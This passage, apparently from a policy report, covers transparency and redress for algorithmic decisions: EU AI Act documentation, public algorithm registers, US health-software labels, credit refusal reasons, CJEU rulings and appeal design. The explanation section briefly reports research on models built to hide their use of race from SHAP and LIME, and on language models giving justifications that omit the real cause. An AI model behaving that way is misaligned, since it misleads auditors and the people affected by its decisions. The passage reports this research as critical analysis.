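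These companies' general disclosure has become less complete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had never scored before, including xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The developers were especially secretive about their training data and about how people use the models after release, and an outsider who suspects bias would need to know about both.

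Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects and found uneven progress. It also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information to private recipients instead of the public.

### Documentation and logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to write two main documents. The first, the technical documentation, is for the authorities. In it the provider must explain its main design choices, including its assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used, what the system optimises and which trade-offs the provider made. The provider must also describe where the data came from and how it tested for discriminatory effects, and attach test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this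 file for ten years after the system's release. The file would cover most of the fields in the entry above, though the Act does not require providers to record rejected purposes or dissent.

The instructions for use give the deployer the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. An employer that buys the hiring software should therefore receive error rates for groups A and B, but a reluctant provider could cite the words "when appropriate" to justify omitting them.

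The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Except for remote biometric identification, it leaves the details largely to the provider. A useful log for the hiring software would contain, for each applicant:

- the software version and pass mark;
- the information the software read, its score and its recommendation;
- the recruiter's decision, with the reason for any override.

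An engineer could then rerun a disputed case, and an auditor could compare overrides between groups.

An organisation can see how often human reviewers overrule an AI system only if it records both the system's recommendation and the final decision. Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) cites figures from documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The figures are not broken down by patient group, so they don't show whether the AI or the clinicians treated some patients less favourably.

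Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short to detect bias. In the earlier monitoring example, an employer needed about ten months of applications to find a ten-point gap in true-positive rates. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Keeping data longer increases the harm from a leak, but an employer can reduce that harm by replacing names with codes and storing the key elsewhere.

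### Three public registers

Internal records are of little use to people who do not know that a system exists, so several governments publish lists of the algorithms that public bodies use. The table compares two of these lists with the EU's planned database of high-risk systems.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Central departments and the public bodies attached to them | No general legal duty; ministries set their own targets | Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them |
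| Main fields | Purpose, owner, alternatives considered, role of staff, data, risks, appeals | Purpose, legal basis, data, risks, impact assessments, status | Provider, purpose, brief account of data and logic, status, instructions for use |
| Entries | 125 (April 2026) | 1,421 (April 2026) | None required yet |

#### The UK's recording standard

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. By early 2023 it had released six reports from pilots, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. The reports covered police forces, regulators and central administrations. Filing was slow while it was voluntary or loosely enforced, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that filing became mandatory in 2025 and that departments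 met a target to publish records by the end of that year for all the relevant tools they had identified by March.

That target left out the public bodies attached to departments, and local councils and police forces do not have to file. Each department also decides which of its tools are in scope. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a missing entry whether a department has no such tool, considers it exempt or has overlooked it.

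Each record has two tiers, which Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes as a plain-language summary for the public and detailed information for experts. The government commissioned a small study of public attitudes before designing the standard. Participants wanted the technical information to be available but mostly expected experts and journalists to read it on their behalf.

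#### The Dutch register

The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 513 participating organisations as of June 2026, and the number of descriptions rose from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. The register includes municipalities, and many of its entries describe simple rules, such as checking number plates to see whether a vehicle may enter a pedestrian zone. Its size therefore doesn't mean that the Dutch state uses eleven times as many algorithms as the British one.

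Entries also vary in quality. The Algorithm Register classes a tool that checks residents' details for municipal services as "impactful", but the impact assessment field in the tool's entry reads "not filled in". The tool was still in development, so the municipality may have planned an assessment for later, but the entry mentions no such plan.

Some of the most important systems were added to the register late. According to a finance ministry letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, the ministry planned to register the algorithms of the tax and customs services in 2025 but those of the benefits agency, which switched off its risk model in 2020, only in 2026. The economic affairs ministry set an even easier target, asking each of its organisations to publish at least one impactful algorithm, if it had any, by the end of 2025, according to a letter on the same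 site. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), has called for registration to become mandatory for government organisations.

There is little evidence about who reads the register. *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, by the Dutch research institute Waag, recommends the register to people who help others with digital public services, since they could look up the algorithm behind a client's problem. It adds that making algorithms visible achieves little unless people know how to use the information. Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model was useful because it explained how staff handled a flagged application.

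#### The planned EU database

The EU database will be the first of the three to cover private companies. Providers of hiring, credit or education software will have to register before putting it on the market. The entry must include the instructions for use, so the public may see error rates by group if the instructions give them. Public bodies that use such systems must also register and summarise their fundamental-rights assessments. Private employers do not have to register, so a job applicant could find the software in the database without learning which companies use it. Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only authorities can read.

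The hardest companies for outsiders to check are those that decide their system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed category. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these companies should no longer have to register. Lawmakers amended the duty but kept it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). A campaign group will therefore be able to look for companies that have exempted their software for employers and question their reasons.

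None of the three registers requires the filer to state what gaps between groups it would tolerate. A reader can learn that a public body considered bias, but often can't learn how large a gap it was prepared to accept.

### The US label for predictive health software

For almost two years, American hospitals have had access to a standard description of many of the predictive tools they buy. A January 2024 rule from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, applied to companies that sell certified electronic health records. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified records, according to the proposal to amend the rule (Federal Register, 2025). From January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool with its records software, such as a sepsis warning, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool.

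The company had to list details of the tool, including who had built and paid for it, its intended use, the patients it was meant for, its known limits and the data behind it. The company also had to explain how it had tried to make the tool fair, and report measures of validity and fairness from its tests. It could mark some results as unavailable, such as tests on data from other hospitals. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label.

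ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, and ONC counts the change to predictive tools among the revisions. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that developers will also no longer have to manage the tools' risks or keep that information up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duty still applies in early December.

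According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the medical-device regulator and the federal rule against discrimination. The office expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion, but this figure doesn't show how much the labels cost. The law firm Reed Smith reported that, at the proposal stage, the office had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

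A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This is a good reply to the argument about clinicians, because a doctor on a night shift has no time to study a model's training data, but a purchasing committee can reject a tool because its maker tested it on too few Black patients. The commenters' argument would be stronger with figures on how often committees had done so.

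Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not. The federal rule against discrimination still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools, even though they will lose their automatic right to the information.

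### Paperwork for defence

Critics object that people write this documentation to protect themselves. Staff who expect an examiner or a court to read a record will describe every decision as careful, much as some lenders wrote their justification memos to look credible to regulators. Australia's experience with public statements supports the critics. Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to locate or contained little of substance.

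A form that asks for specific, dated facts is harder to fill with reassurance. "We are committed to fairness" could appear in any of the Australian statements, but it does not answer a question about the largest gap the agency will accept. An internal auditor can also test the records by trying to reconstruct the decisions behind ten old entries. If the auditor cannot find out who set the tolerance, or if no entry in two years contains any dissent, the organisation is probably keeping the records to defend itself. Full records still take work to keep, so an organisation should keep them for systems that affect people's jobs, money or health. A line in the inventory is enough for a tool that assigns meeting rooms.

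### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies also fear that competitors will copy what they disclose. This fear is reasonable for source code, training data and the weight a model gives each input, but much less so for results by group. A competitor cannot rebuild hiring software from knowing that it passes 52% of group A and 31% of group B.

Disclosure can also help people game a system. If applicants learn that the software scores a particular phrase highly, they will add it to their CVs whether or not they have the skill. The concern is greater for fraud models, whose makers don't want people to know what triggers an investigation. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British charity, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain an internal fairness analysis of a model that selects welfare claims for fraud checks. It found significant disparities by characteristics including age, disability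 and nationality. Officials withheld which groups were worse off, saying they wanted to stop fraudsters from gaming the system.

An honest claimant probably could not exploit the redacted information, because people cannot change their age to avoid a check. An organised gang might use it to choose which identities to steal or use, so the officials had some reason for concern. But the redaction also prevented people whom the model wrongly selected from knowing that they belonged to an affected group. Officials could have published the disparities in broad categories and kept the model's inputs and thresholds secret.

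Tiered access applies the same idea more generally. The maker of the hiring software could divide its information like this:

| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Purpose, forbidden uses, types of data, results by group, date of the last test |
| Employers that buy the software | All of that, plus results at their own pass mark, known faults and changes in each version |
| Regulators and auditors bound by confidentiality | All of that, plus code, data and complete decision records |

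The AI Act follows a similar pattern, with a public database, instructions for deployers and technical documentation for the authorities. But a company can put anything embarrassing in the most restricted tier, which is the trend Partnership on AI warns about. Results by group should therefore be public unless the organisation can name a specific harm from publishing them.

### Tests as evidence in lawsuits

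A company that measures a selection ratio of 0.60 creates a document that a rejected applicant's lawyer can demand. Some executives may conclude that it is safer not to test. The New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them seem to have reasoned similarly.

Not knowing that a system is biased gives an organisation limited protection. Where disparate-impact law applies, an applicant can sue whether or not the employer knew that its selection rates differed between groups, and can often calculate the ratio of those rates from the employer's hiring records. South Wales Police lost its case partly because it had not made reasonable enquiries about bias. California's employment rules go further by making evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A company that tested its software, found a gap and repaired it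 would be in a much better position than one that never looked, and a company that found a gap and did nothing would be in the worst position of the three.

Since 1996, US credit law has let a lender keep the results of a voluntary self-test for bias out of a lawsuit, provided that it corrects any likely violation it finds. But the protection covers only tests that produce new information, for example when a lender sends pairs of trained testers to apply for loans. It doesn't cover statistics that a lender calculates from its existing loan files, which excludes much of the testing that lenders do on their models. If Congress extended the protection to those tests, more lenders might look for bias, but borrowers whom a biased model had already turned down would lose some of the best evidence for their claims.

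## Explaining decisions to the people affected and hearing their challenges

An employer that rejects a job applicant can tell her that it used AI, what the main reasons were, what would have changed the result and how to contest it.

| What the employer tells her | Example | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it used an AI system | "Software scored your application and no recruiter read it" | Ask for a person to read it |
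| The main reasons | "A 14-month gap in employment; no forklift licence" | Correct a mistake, such as a licence the software missed |
| What would have changed the result | "With a licence you would have passed" | Decide whether to get one before applying again |
| How to contest it | "Write to us by 15 January" | Appeal |

If the employer leaves out the first item, she may never ask for the others. She can learn from a public register that a system exists, but not that the employer used it on her application.

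### How organisations work out the reasons

The reasons for a decision are easiest to find when a system simply adds up points. If an applicant scores too low for a loan, the bank can find the main reasons by comparing her points on each factor with those of other applicants. The official commentary on US credit rules accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants, and the choice can change which reasons the bank identifies.

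| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 52 |
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 32 | 27 |
| Time at address | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | 110 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt when compared with people who barely passed, and on payment history when compared with everyone (12 points in each case). Both statements are true, so a bank that gives only one reason influences what she will try to fix.

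Many complex models don't produce a score by adding up points for each input, so engineers use separate software afterwards to estimate how much each input contributed. SHAP, a common method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, starts with a typical applicant's details and replaces them one at a time with the real applicant's. It records how much the score changes at each step, then averages each detail's effect over the possible orders of replacement.

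For example, suppose a typical applicant scores 70. An otherwise typical applicant scores 60 with a new job, 65 with high debt, and 40 with both. If the software substitutes the new job first, the score drops 10 points for the job and another 20 for the debt. In the other order, it drops 5 for the debt and 25 for the job. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 17.5 of the 30 lost points to the job and 12.5 to the debt.

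These figures don't show the applicant what to change. If the pass mark is 68, staying longer in her job would raise her score only to 65, and paying off her debt would raise it only to 60. A counterfactual explanation is more useful here because it describes changes that would have produced a different result, such as doing both of these things. But there are often many such changes, and the organisation chooses which to mention. The advice may also be out of date if the bank updates its model before she reapplies.

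After-the-fact methods can also misdescribe the model. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. An organisation could also manipulate the explanations deliberately. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that used race to make decisions on real people's records but ignored it on the artificial records that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, use to probe a model. The resulting explanations often attributed the decisions to an irrelevant input instead of race.

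A language model can write a fluent reason for rejecting a CV, but that reason may not be what influenced the result. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Companies have since replaced the models they tested. An employer can check any stated reason by changing the CV detail it cites and running the model again several times.

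### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a congressional committee, which argued that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. The committee also wanted rejected applicants to learn where their credit was weak.

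A lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It must give its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages giving more than four. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but it can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against her. She learns which factors to look at, but not how far she fell short or what would have been enough.

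In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms were complex. A year later it added that they could not choose the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that it withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that it withdrew several items on AI-based refusals. The withdrawals did not change the regulation, which still requires specific reasons.

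The CFPB's July 2026 rule on disparate impact did not remove this duty either. In the agency's view, a lender must still tell each rejected applicant why it refused them, but federal credit law does not require it to justify unintended racial disparities in its refusals.

### Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids organisations to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated processing alone. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

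The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in December 2023 how this applies when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but said the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions. This left a gap in her protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender could not explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

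The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling sets no percentage, so it is unclear how often a lender must depart from the scores before they stop being decisive.

*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, 2023) treats the ruling as important for AI-based decisions in general. The ruling could also apply to an employer whose recruiters read only the applications its software passes, or almost always follow the software's recommendations.

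In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. That company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year to check the company's explanation.

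In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The CJEU did not require the company to disclose its formula, holding that a complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

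If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot deny customers such information as a general rule, as Austrian law had done.

Most customers will find a short explanation more useful than a formula, but harder to verify. A company could give CK a plausible summary that did not match its model, and she would need a regulator or court to check the summary, which can take years. OQ complained in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but in 2025 the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

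### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, she can ask the deployer what role the system played in the decision and what its main elements were. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

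Article 86 can cover a recruiter who considers the software's recommendation before rejecting someone, because the decision need not be fully automated. It also places the duty on the employer, whereas in SCHUFA the duty fell on the company that calculated the score. An employer that buys hiring software should therefore require the supplier by contract to provide reasons for individual results.

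It is unclear when people can start using this right. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the 2026 amendment delayed Chapter III, Sections 1–3, until December 2027 for listed systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment left other dates unchanged. This suggests that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

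However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until they apply. The Act's exemption for many older systems (EUR-Lex) would also limit the right to an explanation. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system starts only in December 2027, so an applicant may already have the right to an explanation but not be told that such a system is being used, which would prompt her to request one.

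The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets borrowers ask for an explanation and human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. National laws implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If they refuse to explain, they should give reasons within a short deadline. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, and then complain to the authorities. This would make the right more useful, but Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and companies are unlikely to volunteer that they tested their software badly.

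### Hidden use and gaps in redress in the United Kingdom

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often do not know when AI is affecting them. Its examples include AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. UK data-protection law already lets people contest some significant automated decisions, but the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Several regulators each deal with part of the problem and none coordinates the others, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress.

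The committee also objected that large AI developers can pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. In the hiring example, a small employer might have to defend a rejection that only the software company can explain. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Sometimes that would be the employer, such as when it raised the pass mark or used the software for a job it was not built for.

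The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments, and the group joined others in writing to the prime minister.

### How true explanations can hide group bias

Suppose hiring software rejects two applicants for the same warehouse job, one from group A and one from group B. Each learns that the main reason was a 14-month gap in employment, and that they would have passed without it. Both explanations are true, and the software applied the same rule to both people. The table gives the main reason for every rejection among 100 applicants from each group.

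| Main reason for rejection | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No required licence | 20 | 20 |
| Too little experience | 20 | 19 |
| Gap in employment | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 69 |

If everyone in the third row would have passed without the gap, the rule about gaps accounts for the entire difference between the groups. Neither applicant could learn this from their own explanation. An appeal would not reveal it either, because a reviewer who checked the two files would find a real gap in each and might uphold both rejections.

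The table does not show that the rule is unfair. The employer still has to find out whether people with gaps do the job less well, or whether past recruiters disliked gaps. But it will only know to check if someone collects the reasons and complaints, compares them by group and sends the results to the people who oversee the software.

### What a working appeal route needs

For the hiring software, the employer could set up an appeal route like this:

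1. The rejection letter states that the employer used software, gives the main reasons and explains how to appeal.
2. The applicant has 30 days to appeal and can send new evidence. The employer replies within ten working days, while it can still offer an interview.
3. A senior recruiter who did not make the first decision reads the application before seeing the software's score. This recruiter can overturn the rejection without the hiring manager's permission.
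4. If the appeal succeeds, the employer corrects the record, invites the applicant and looks for other people affected by the same mistake.
5. Each month, the employer reports appeals and overturned decisions by reason and group to the unit that tests the software, which can refer a pattern to the review board.

A short deadline is dangerous if people do not see the notice. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could treat not replying within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

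The third step matters because the person who hears a complaint often cannot change the result. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes German banks where automated systems mark applications green, yellow or red. Risk analysts decide the yellow cases, but front-desk staff generally cannot change a clear red one. Customers often don't know why a bank refused them, and staff often know too little about the system to explain the decision. One adviser thought the bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker suggested processing the application manually. A formal appeal route would give the same chance of manual processing to customers whose adviser did not consult a colleague.

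Human reviewers can repeat a system's bias or add their own, so the employer should have a second person reread a sample of failed appeals.

### How many people appeal and how often they succeed

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, although they cover decisions by staff as well as software. KFF, a health-policy organisation, found that in 2023 private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, so appeals changed fewer than one in ten refusals. In the federal insurance marketplace that year, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered.

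People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the high success rate of Medicare appeals does not mean that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. But it is a good reason to check refusals that nobody appealed. The figures also don't show whether some groups appeal less often than others, a difference that can make pooled complaints misleading. Suppose the employer collects ten months of appeals about the hiring software.

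| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 480 | 690 |
| Appealed | 60 | 30 |
| Overturned on appeal | 15 | 15 |
| Success rate | 25% | 50% |

People from B appealed about a third as often as people from A, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. Counting only complaints would make the software seem to treat A worse, and counting only overturned decisions would show no difference. The software may make more mistakes about B, or people from B may appeal only when their cases are especially strong. The random blind rereading in the employer's monitoring plan would help show which explanation is right, because it includes rejections that nobody appealed. If recruiters find more mistakes in B's files, the testing unit should look for the cause, and the employer should reopen the affected applications even if the applicants never complained.
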